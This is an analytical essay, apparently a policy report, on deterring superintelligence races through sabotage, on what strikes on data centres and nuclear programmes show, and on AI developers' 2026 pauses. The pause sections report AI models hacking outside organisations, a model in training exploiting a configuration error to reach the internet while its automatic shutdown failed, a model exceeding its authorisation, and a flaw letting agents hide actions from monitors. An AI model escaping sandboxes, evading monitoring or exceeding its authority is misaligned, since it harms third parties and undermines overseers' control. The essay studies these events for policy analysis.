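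Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence services and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare attacks on their technology, so states could build on existing work. They also expect attitudes to change once governments understand the stakes; mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Their reply may hold for cyberattacks, which are already common between rival states, but a missile strike on a civilian data centre in a nuclear-armed country would be a far greater break with current practice.

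The difference matters because the most believable attacks may be the least effective. Using the table's numbers, a cyberattack with a 30% chance of stopping the project would prevent an expected loss of 15 for the attacker. If carrying it out meant a loss of only 5, the threat would be credible, but the racer would still go ahead because its expected gain of 70 would exceed its expected loss of 18. A missile strike with an 80% chance of success would deter the racer if it believed the threat. But the strike would prevent an expected loss of only 40, so if the attacker expected to lose 60 through retaliation, the racer would have good reason to doubt the threat.

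Carrying out several small attacks first is supposed to make a state more believable when it threatens a large one. But each small attack also warns the rival to move its chips, repair weaknesses and prepare its own retaliation. Whether this gradual escalation helps therefore depends on whether the attacker can escalate faster than the rival can prepare.

The threat could be more effective if the state making it also offered to restrain its own projects. Delaney thinks China would probably provoke the United States if it sabotaged American projects while expanding its own. If China agreed to slow down too, the American government could stop without expecting China to overtake it, and could say it was stopping for safety reasons. The United States would then have less to gain from racing, and giving in would be less humiliating.

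### The risk of war

Rehman and colleagues warned that a government with poor intelligence about a rival's project might attack it when it was nowhere near superintelligence, and they called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act, and that trying to prevent it is self-defence. They argue that any race to superintelligence would tempt frightened states to attack, and that MAIM would at least provide warnings and smaller steps before a war. They add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models.

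This is a fair answer if states would attack anyway. But a public doctrine could make attacks more likely by giving military planners a reason to prepare them and leaders a reputation to defend. If no government would otherwise have considered bombing a data centre, MAIM would create the danger it was meant to manage. The case for the recommendation therefore relies heavily on the prediction, which Delaney gives about a one in four chance.

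Better security could also make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) is sympathetic to deterrence because it could slow both sides, but warns that if frontier projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. A state would then have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Some RAND researchers would rather make states less afraid of losing the race. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasises resilience, and aims to discourage conflict without disrupting American progress in AI. If a country could survive a rival's breakthrough, it would have less to lose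 by waiting and the rival would have less to gain by racing. In the example above, if *L* fell from 50 to 35, an attack with a 65% chance of success would no longer be worthwhile. But if the prize stayed at 100, the racer could continue without fear of sabotage, so resilience might prevent a war without halting the project.

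## Could sabotage find a project and delay it for long?

To halt a rival's AI project by sabotage, a state must recognise in time that the project is dangerous and then delay it long enough to matter. No state is known to have attacked a data centre for that purpose. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine damaged commercial data centres in 2026, and states have attacked their rivals' nuclear programmes several times. Those attacks provide some evidence of how quickly the targets recover.

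### What a rival can see

Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, blurred its cloud data centres on its own online maps, but this did little to hide the one in Kaluga, south-west of Moscow. City documents recorded when its first phase opened, and the grid operator reported that the data centre could draw up to 49 megawatts, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days*.

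As a rule of thumb, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips need at least 70 megawatts, so 49 megawatts could supply up to 70,000 of them. An analyst who knew only the power figure might have suspected a large AI training cluster, but Yandex trained its language models mainly on three supercomputers at two other sites. TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes* puts their combined peak at about 70 petaflops, which works out at roughly 3,600 of the older A100 chips.

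The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies on watching computing power, chips and data centres. These show how big a project is, but a better algorithm, a new model design or more efficient use of data may matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 because the Chinese company had built it with much less infrastructure than they thought necessary.

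Arnold worries about both false alarms and missed threats. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a new design and do nothing until China had won. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. Suppose an intelligence service watches 20 projects, one of which is close to a dangerous threshold. If it has a 90% chance of flagging that one and a 10% chance of flagging each of the others, it should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. A stricter test might lower the two chances to 60% and 2%. Most alarms would then be correct, but the service would miss the dangerous project 40% of the time.

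Arnold adds that progress may come in bursts too quick for spies to report, and that at least a dozen American companies are developing frontier models, some at several sites. A government afraid of sabotage would also have good reason to spread false information that makes its projects look less advanced. Spying might make matters worse, because the information that shows how close a rival is to superintelligence could also help the spy's own country build it.

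Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a capable state can spy on a project, because security at most AI companies is so lax that foreign spies can get at their information, presumably including test results and research plans. They also expect fully automated research to need months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for spies to notice. And they don't think a threshold has to be exact to deter.

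The point about spying is strong, but it applies more to American companies than to Chinese ones. Arnold thinks Chinese developers are harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the government and the state's freedom to watch its citizens, although many of these developers publish their models. China might therefore know far more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones. This advantage would shrink if American companies improved their security, which they have other good reasons to do.

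An inexact threshold is acceptable if the first response is mild. Even if two out of three alarms were false, a government might still risk a small cyberattack, since a mistake would do little harm. It would need much better evidence before firing missiles at a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

### What the owner can restore from copies

An attack can destroy a data centre, but the project may lose little that it can't replace. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the owner could rebuild or move training to another site. The length of the delay would depend on what the attack destroyed.

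| Loss | Could the developer restore it from a copy? | What determines the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, power and cooling | No | How fast it can build, or rent space elsewhere |
| Chips | No | New supplies, and how many chips it can take from other work |
| Weights, code and training data | Yes, if a copy exists at another site | Time to copy the files and redo any work since the last copy |
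| Staff | No | Hiring, and how much the remaining colleagues know |
| Research ideas | Mostly, from documents and colleagues | Usually little, unless only a few people understood them |

Weights are the easiest to protect. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Developers also save copies of a model at intervals during training so they can resume after an ordinary breakdown. Keeping copies in several places protects against bombs but gives thieves more places to steal from.

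Chips are a more serious loss. Suppose a company is halfway through a 60-day training run when an attack destroys all 100,000 chips it is using. It has a copy of the half-trained model, and after a month it finds 50,000 similar chips elsewhere. The second half of the run now takes 60 days instead of 30, so, including the month spent finding chips, the model is two months late. Without a copy, the company would have to start again and would be four months late. If it had the copy but could find only 10,000 chips, the delay would be ten months.

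The AI Futures Project estimates that the American lead over China is four to eight months. If so, a two-month delay would not let China catch up, but a ten-month delay might. The shorter delay is more plausible for a large developer with several sites. Final training runs accounted for less than a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, so the company could have replaced a lost cluster by cancelling experiments, if those experiments ran at another site.

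Covert tampering could cause a longer delay than the loss of one site. If nobody noticed for months that a saboteur had tampered with a model's training, the copies saved after it began would contain the same fault. Staff would have to work out when the tampering started and how much of their later research they could trust.

### Data centres damaged in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone came down near an AWS facility in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). AWS divides each region into availability zones, sets of data centres meant to back one another up. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the Emirates' three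 zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed.

In April, disruption to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. At the end of that month, AWS still expected to restore its Bahrain and Emirati regions within several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). In September, AWS said it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or in one of the Emirati zones. It said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). The Bahrain region will therefore probably have been down for more than eight months by then.

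Most customers recovered much sooner than the data centers did. After the March strike, AWS advised customers in Bahrain to move their work to other regions, and most had done so before the April failure, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. A frontier developer with copies and spare chips abroad could do the same, although it would be harder to find room for a very large training run than for a bank's website.

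A Russian attack destroyed the Kyiv data centre of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost on 23 September but affected only about one customer in 20, because the company had already reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*.

Ukraine retaliated between 8 and 11 October with drone strikes on three of Yandex's five data centres, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. The Sasovo and Vladimir sites housed the three supercomputers. Early reports suggested a disaster for Russian AI. *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia*, a UA.News article based on an investigation by the Russian outlet T-invariant, said that soot had entered the servers through a cooling system that used outside air, and that cleaning them might take six months. Replacing damaged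 A100 chips under Western sanctions would take years.

On 26 October, Yandex said that all three machines had survived, and that it was moving them to separate sites and would keep using them to train language models (Rossiyskaya Gazeta, *"Яндекс" разместил три своих суперкомпьютера на новых площадках*, 2026). If that is true, the two in Sasovo were out of use for at least 18 days, plus the time needed to set them up again. But Yandex had good reason to reassure its customers and investors, and no independent inspection has confirmed the claim. On 29 October, it withdrew its revenue and profit forecasts for 2026 (Kommersant, *«Яндекс» отозвал прежние прогнозы по выручке и EBITDA после атак на дата-центры*, 2026).

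Yandex had restored access to 90.47% of customer data by 23 October, according to company figures in Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» сообщил о сохранности суперкомпьютеров после атак ВСУ* (2026). The total later reached 97.16%. TechRadar reported that Yandex could not recover the remaining 2.84% because equipment was damaged and no backups existed, but that customers who had switched on its backup tools lost nothing.

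The uncertainty about the supercomputers would be a problem for anyone using sabotage to halt a project. For more than two weeks, outsiders couldn't tell whether Yandex had lost 18 days of training or several years. A government might overestimate the damage and relax while its rival resumed work, or underestimate it and attack again needlessly.

Yandex is an imperfect guide to what would happen to a frontier developer. It had to move only about 3,600 chips, while OpenAI used more than 100,000 to train GPT-6 Astra. But an American company that lost its chips could buy more, whereas Russia has very little access to new ones. The attacks also had other purposes. Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could hit data centres, according to a senior official familiar with the operation cited in mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026).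 A state trying to stop AI training would have chosen its targets and timing differently, and might have damaged the supercomputers more.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes come closer to what MAIM proposes, since the attackers did want to delay a rival's technology. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it started running. Historians disagree about how much time the strike gained, partly because they disagree about whether Iraq could have used the reactor to make a bomb.

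Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the strike forced Iraq to take a slower technical route to a bomb but also led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret weapons programme. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon. Foreign intelligence services had known about the reactor but missed much of the secret work, and inspectors discovered its extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

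Stuxnet, malicious software usually attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated in 2010 that Iran had replaced about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges around the end of 2009. Officials in the Obama administration put the delay at 18 months to two years, the New York Times reported in 2012. Ivanka Barzashka argued in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013) that the effect was much smaller, because Iran's capacity to enrich uranium grew during the attack.

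After an explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly building at Natanz in July 2020, Iran blamed sabotage and said it would build the replacement inside a nearby mountain. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. In a leaked early assessment, the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that Iran's nuclear programme had been delayed by a few months, while the Pentagon said on 2 July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

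Iran then suspended cooperation with IAEA inspectors, who could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. By early March 2026 the United States and Israel were fighting Iran again.

None of these attacks ended a programme. The delays may have been worthwhile, because a government can use a year to negotiate, prepare or wait for a change of leadership. But the length of a delay is hard to estimate. Estimates for Iran in 2025 range from a few months to two years, even though inspectors had monitored the programme for decades and satellites could photograph the craters. An estimate for an AI project would be even less certain.

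There are already signs that data centre owners will respond as Iran did. The Emirates are considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant buildings for a large AI project, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel. Ukraine is moving some of its digital infrastructure underground, and Yandex is separating its supercomputers. If the largest data centres are as hard to put underground as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, protecting them will be slow and expensive, and the expense may itself delay a project.

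### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Israel could destroy Osirak in one raid because Iraq had only one such reactor, and Iraq could not copy it. American AI companies own or rent computing power at many sites, some abroad. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google run data centres in the Gulf, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. To stop an American developer with computing power there, China might have to attack the Emirates as well as the United States. Even then, other American developers would be working on similar models.

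The comparison holds better for a single large training run, which still needs many chips close together. Connor Martin, who wrote the Council's analysis, notes that data centres are hard to defend because they are large and immobile, and that they are expensive and slow to replace. An attacker could therefore interrupt the biggest run in progress, though the company's weights and staff would probably survive at other sites.

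Commercial data centres also serve people with no connection to AI research. The attack on Sasovo disrupted payments, railway services and news sites, and forced a bus company near Moscow to stop selling tickets online, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*. By contrast, almost nobody outside the Iraqi nuclear programme depended on Osirak. An attack on a cloud provider's data centre could shut down hospitals and banks but leave the AI project running elsewhere.

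Under the laws of war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Kubo Mačák, a humanitarian law expert quoted by mitk.am, says a data centre that stores military intelligence or runs military AI tools might qualify. An attack on one where a company is training a general-purpose model for sale would be much harder to justify, because the attacker would have to argue that the model would become a weapon, probably before training was finished.

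## What have developers stopped on their own, and who decided?

A developer can stop its own project much more easily than a rival state can, because it knows where its models are running and can switch them off. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stopped or postponed some of their work in 2026. Most of the stops whose length is known lasted days or weeks, and none covered a whole project.

In the table, an incident is something a model did without its developer's authorisation, and a precautionary stop is one made before any incident. The table leaves out the June suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the US government ordered, and the staggered release of GPT-5.6, which the government requested.

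| When in 2026 | Developer | What stopped | Reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | Precaution | June |
| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model built for very long tasks | Incident | Access restored under monitoring |
| From July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet | Incident | Lifted one workload at a time |
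| Summer | Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and higher-risk RL environments | Probably incidents | Several weeks for the RL environments |
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | RL training of the latest models meant for release | Incident and precaution | Two weeks |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned frontier RL run | Incident and precaution | 28 August |
| Disclosed 15 September | Meta | Release of a Muse model | Safety and security concerns | Unclear |
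| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use with tools of its most capable models | Incident | 11 days |
| Reported 28 September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour in internal tests | Open-ended |
| Disclosed 30 November | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Precaution | When filters against misuse improve |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | Precaution | At least six weeks |

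### OpenAI's stops in July and August

The first of OpenAI's stops affected only its own staff. OpenAI had announced in about May that an unreleased model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. It had designed the model to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that during limited internal use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on that behaviour, strengthened the model's safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. It could do this quickly because only a limited group inside the company had been using the model.

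The larger stops came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one.

On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in RL training, both because of an attack that had already happened and because of what the next model might be able to do. OpenAI used the two weeks to test its research environments for weaknesses and to monitor more of its training.

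OpenAI's largest planned RL run stayed on hold for longer, while researchers looked to smaller runs for evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*, its account of the following month. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

Fortune called this the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development because of safety concerns. That is fair if it refers to training, but OpenAI had already restricted internal use of the long-horizon model for a similar reason.

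Some of the slowdown continued after the pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the inference computing it covers, so a research job that needs 1,000 chips to run a model would need roughly another 200 to monitor it. A company that adopts such safeguards will work somewhat more slowly even when no work is paused.

### The September pause

On 20 September, a model in training at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access and contacted another company's chatbot. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). If the alert was of the most serious kind, OpenAI's August rules gave staff 30 minutes to rule out a real problem or pause the activity.

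OpenAI then went beyond the affected run and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as internal work in which those models used tools. The pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that customers could use the released models throughout.

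Before the restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training environments. It had already removed many internet connections after the Hugging Face attack but had kept some for purposes such as logging and authentication. The agents found weaknesses in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

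OpenAI described all this publicly on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, three weeks after training had resumed. The Tribune reported that OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That assurance is fairly narrow, because there might still be routes that take more effort, or easy ones that the monitors would detect. In September the monitors did detect the problem, but the automatic shutdown didn't work.

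One restriction from the pause is still in place. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without internet access, using a stored collection of web pages instead. It plans to continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI has not explained what those improvements would be. Outsiders therefore can't predict when the restriction will end, and they will have no published standard for judging a decision to lift it.

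METR, which measures AI capabilities and risks, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

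### Withheld releases

GPT-6.1 Astra was due for public release in October. On 28 September, while the training pause was still in force, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation during internal tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns that OpenAI's researchers had raised.

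The decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra protects customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but OpenAI still has the model. Three days later, the company resumed internal inference of its frontier models, which may include Astra. A model that exceeds its authority could also cause trouble inside the company, where it might have access to code and research systems. The October safeguards therefore matter more for this model than the decision not to sell it.

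Meta's case is less clear. According to ETV Bharat, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said on 15 September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, but suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. In August, Meta had disclosed that a Muse model hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. The incident may have contributed to the delay, but Zuckerberg's remark does not establish that it did, or that any training stopped.

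Anthropic has held back finished models too. In October Amodei wrote that the company had withheld Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about the company's promises, quotes the remark and points out that he made it months afterwards.

On 30 November, Amodei said that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models, and that postponing internal and commercial launches had led to "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. The pause applies to some newer models, which Anthropic says it will withhold until its classifiers block misuse better. Customers might not notice the pause, since the products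 on sale are still improving.

### Anthropic's summer halts and its pretraining delay

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had hacked three organisations during security evaluations, which staff discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. A month later, the company reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks). These halts were probably a response to the hacking. They stopped some of the activities most likely to cause another incident but allowed other kinds of training to continue.

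The delay Amodei announced on 30 November affects an earlier stage of development. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next frontier model in November and has moved the start to January. Amodei said the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model acts as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision.

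Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model, which does not exist yet, though some headlines described this as a pause in releasing it. Anthropic's current products remain available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Smaller research projects also continue, and according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that they will recover part of the lost time. If researchers use the six weeks to find a more efficient training method, the next model could arrive less than six weeks late.

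The staff transfers may have a longer effect. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams responsible for RL training, pretraining and inference. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company is now transferring more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Those people won't automatically return to their old teams when pretraining begins. Their absence could slow later models as well, unless Anthropic replaces them or automates what they did.

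Anthropic is also setting up tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and replacing some outside software with its own. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number indicates how much work was needed, but not how hard the weights now are to steal, since a capable thief might need only one remaining weakness.

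Amodei said he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The halt is therefore conditional, but Amodei has not said what test result or level of security would count as satisfactory. A company that stops after an incident has a particular fault to repair before it restarts, whereas the end of a precautionary stop depends entirely on the standard the company chooses. Anthropic could meet its standard honestly, or lower it if the work is unfinished in January.

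Alongside the delay, Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

### Who can order a stop

OpenAI gives its staff the power to stop a single activity. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, which apply the 30-minute rule. Of the three companies, OpenAI has described the authority to stop most clearly. In the same account, it does not say who can allow the activity to resume or who decided on the two-week pause.

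Larger decisions go to senior management. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and the chief executive or someone he designates decides. The board can reverse the decision. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, so these arrangements may change.

The board also has a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI said in September 2024 could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's commitments to state attorneys general during its restructuring in October 2025 also let the committee halt a release even when the model met the company's own risk limits. The committee could therefore have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra, though there is no public evidence that it did. Its stated power over releases is less suited to the September case, because the danger there arose during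 training and staff had minutes to react.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of approving important decisions about training and deployment. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and may have changed who makes these decisions.

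The trust is a separate body whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic designed it in 2023 to choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. It could therefore influence a decision to stop by changing the directors, who can replace the chief executive. That would take far too long to stop a training run that had gone wrong, but it might matter in a dispute lasting months. When Amodei announced the pretraining delay, he wrote that "we recently decided" on higher standards but did not say who had decided.

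Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model if it poses a critical risk that Meta cannot reduce. Senior decision-makers review the risk assessment. Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so the board would find it hard to keep a project stopped against his wishes. He could also keep one stopped when other shareholders wanted it to continue, which a chief executive without that control might not be able to do.

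At all three companies, the people who would approve a long stop are also responsible for the company's commercial success. Safety staff can have real influence, as the objections to GPT-6.1 Astra suggest, but none of these documents lets them keep a whole project stopped if the chief executive and the board want to resume.

### What outsiders cannot confirm

Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, so outsiders had some independent evidence of the event behind OpenAI's first large pause. They have much less evidence for Anthropic's precautionary delay. Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the run begin. Moving the start from November to January could mean a delay of 32 to 91 days, depending on the exact dates, and only Amodei's statement that it is at least six weeks narrows that range.

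The one piece of supporting evidence is Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing. On 26 October, before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in the filing that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so the Tech Trenches post accepts that Anthropic did delay something. The filing also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before the essay drew attention to it. It doesn't show how ready Anthropic was to start in November.

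One reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for their later training, as it would have anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose such a deception. Either could be right, and satellite images of a busy data centre would not settle the matter, because the same chips can do pretraining, RL training or work for customers.

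Motives are just as hard to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when doing so hurts it in the short term, but at other times acts because circumstances force it to, in ways that are not obvious. A late delivery of chips or an unsolved engineering problem could also postpone a training run, and a company would have an incentive to describe the delay as caution. No public evidence shows that this happened at Anthropic, but a reader of the essay could not tell such a delay from a deliberate one.

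The public record is probably also incomplete. In September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May. A company that can keep an incident private for four months can also keep private whether it stopped work afterward.

An outside assessor with enough access could answer many of these questions. Anthropic had already invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. With similar access, an assessor could compare the training schedules from before and after the delay and check how the chips were used during it.

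Companies also have difficulty knowing what standards other companies follow. OpenAI said on 30 November that its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly has to make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories' standards are comparable.

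## Can a developer's own stop last while competitors continue?

A developer that stops alone uses up its lead over competitors, and few leads are long. According to the Associated Press, Amodei thinks the top American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese developers. That is why he called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial.

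### What six weeks cost a developer three months ahead

Suppose a developer is 13 weeks ahead of its closest rival and postpones pretraining for six weeks. Its researchers continue with smaller experiments, which give it a third of its usual progress, or two weeks' worth. (The third is an assumption.) The stop then costs four weeks of progress. The remaining lead is

*L* − *T* × (*r* − *q*),

where *L* is the lead at the start, *T* the length of the stop, *r* the rival's pace as a multiple of its usual pace, and *q* the share of its own usual pace that the stopped developer keeps up. The table measures everything in weeks of progress at the usual pace.

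| What the rival does during the six weeks | Rival's progress | Stopped developer's progress | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its usual pace | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Works 50% faster | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Works twice as fast | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| Also postpones pretraining but continues smaller research | 2 | 2 | 13 |

If the rival kept its usual pace, the developer could stop this way three times and keep its lead, but a fourth stop would put the rival ahead. A rival working 50% faster would have gained three weeks even if the developer had never stopped, so stopping accounts for only four of the seven weeks lost. But if the rival stayed that much faster, it would overtake the developer 18 weeks after the stop began, compared with 26 weeks if the developer had not stopped.

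A developer that stops also loses more progress when research is moving faster. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic in October 2026, a six-week stop meant losing about as much progress as a 12-week stop would have a year earlier.

### How competitors responded

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents kept by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Neon is the only one that clearly came out during Anthropic's delay, which began in November. Its release shows that Anthropic's closest competitors were still putting out new models while Anthropic waited. It isn't evidence that Google sped up in response, because Google must have started training Neon well before the delay began.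 Something similar happened in August, when OpenAI slowed down and Meta pressed on, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had supported Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed with it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Amodei wrote in his essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that pacing means only taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, not halting training. Supporting the call therefore did not oblige anyone to stop, and Google could agree with him and keep releasing models.

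Anthropic can't tell which row of the table it is in, because a rival's releases reveal little about what that rival is training now.

### A model of two racing states

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out when even a competitor that cares only about itself might do better by stopping. Most of the seven are at the Belgian university KU Leuven, and two work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper is a preprint and has not been peer-reviewed.

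The players are two states, each of which makes one choice. A state that races accepts a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence if it wins. A state that pauses removes that chance but moves more slowly. Four parameters determine which choice is better:

- the capability gap, Δ, which is how far the leader is ahead;
- the winner's advantage, *W*, which runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the loser gets nothing;
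- the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, which both states bear, measured against a safe win worth 1;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which covers doubt about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take, and which makes the leader's victory less certain.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Let *P* be a state's own chance of winning in that case, and *s* the 85% chance that a racing winner keeps control. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

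*C* ≥ *W* / (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

If its rival races, it should still pause when

*C* ≥ *sW* / (1 − *s*) × (e^((1 − *s*)/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1.

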